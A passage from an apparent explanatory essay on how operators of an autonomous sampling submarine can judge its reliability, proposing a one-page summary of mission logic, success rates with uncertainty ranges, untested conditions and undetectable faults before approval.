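Suppose the officer is 99 per cent sure that the orders are right, and that when they are right, the submarine succeeds on 60 per cent of missions in murky water. The chance of success is 0.99 × 0.60, or 59.4 per cent. Studying the orders until he was certain of them would raise it only to 60 per cent. A better camera, or waiting a day for the mud to settle, would raise it far more.

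Clear orders might even encourage overtrust. An officer who has checked every branch of the orders and found it sensible may feel that he knows the robot, and extend his justified confidence in the plan to sensors he hasn't examined. The naval group wants the robot tested and certified in addition to having its orders read. The officer therefore needs to see the test results when he approves the orders, in a form that applies to that mission.

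### Before the operator signs

For a sampling mission in murky water, a single page could hold what the operator needs.

| What to show | Example | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Where each path through the orders ends | If the submarine cannot find the site, it returns without a sample and reports "mission complete" | Taking the report for a success |
| The record in the conditions forecast | 12 successes in 20 murky missions; the true rate could be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent | Relying on the 91.5 per cent average |
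| Conditions with no record | No missions in murky water at night | Treating an untested case as a tested one |
| Recent failures and changes | Five of the eight failures came before the latest camera software, and three after it | Trusting a correction before the evidence supports it |
| Faults the submarine cannot detect | A dirty lens produces the same report as an empty seabed | Taking silence for good news |

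The page should show the wide range in the second row, because an operator who sees only "60 per cent" may treat the figure as exact, although it comes from only 20 missions. Even the top of the range is barely above the 80 per cent the mission needs, so an operator who sends the submarine anyway should have a reason, such as a sample that nobody can collect later.

The operator should get the page well before the launch deadline, so that he doesn't have to decide in a hurry, as the evacuees and the Patriot crew did. Before showing him the page, a supervisor could ask him to write down the submarine's chance of success in the day's conditions. Comparing these estimates with the record would measure the operator's calibration without a questionnaire. An operator who wrote about 90 per cent for both clear and murky water would still be trusting an average, and the supervisor could go through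 the murky-water missions with him before he signed.
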